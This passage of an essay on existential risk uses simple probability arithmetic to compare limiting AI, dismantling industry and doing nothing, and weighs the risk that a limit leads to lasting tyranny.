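People who give great weight to future generations have reason to compare the courses by how likely each is to lead to a long and good future. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, doing nothing gives a 50 per cent chance of such a future, and a limit with an even chance of working gives 75 per cent. Dismantling gives 40 per cent, less than doing nothing, if there is an 80 per cent chance that people eventually rebuild industry and their descendants then face the same risk from AI that we do. For dismantling to match the limit, those descendants would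 have to reduce the risk to about 6 per cent. Giving more weight to the future strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but not necessarily the case for dismantling.

It also makes the danger of a lasting dictatorship more important, since Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe too. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, a limit with an even chance of working raises the chance of a good future from 90 to 95 per cent. An extra 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would cancel nearly all of that gain. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, the extra chance of tyranny would have to be about 33 per cent to cancel the gain. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have the most reason to worry about how governments would use their new powers.
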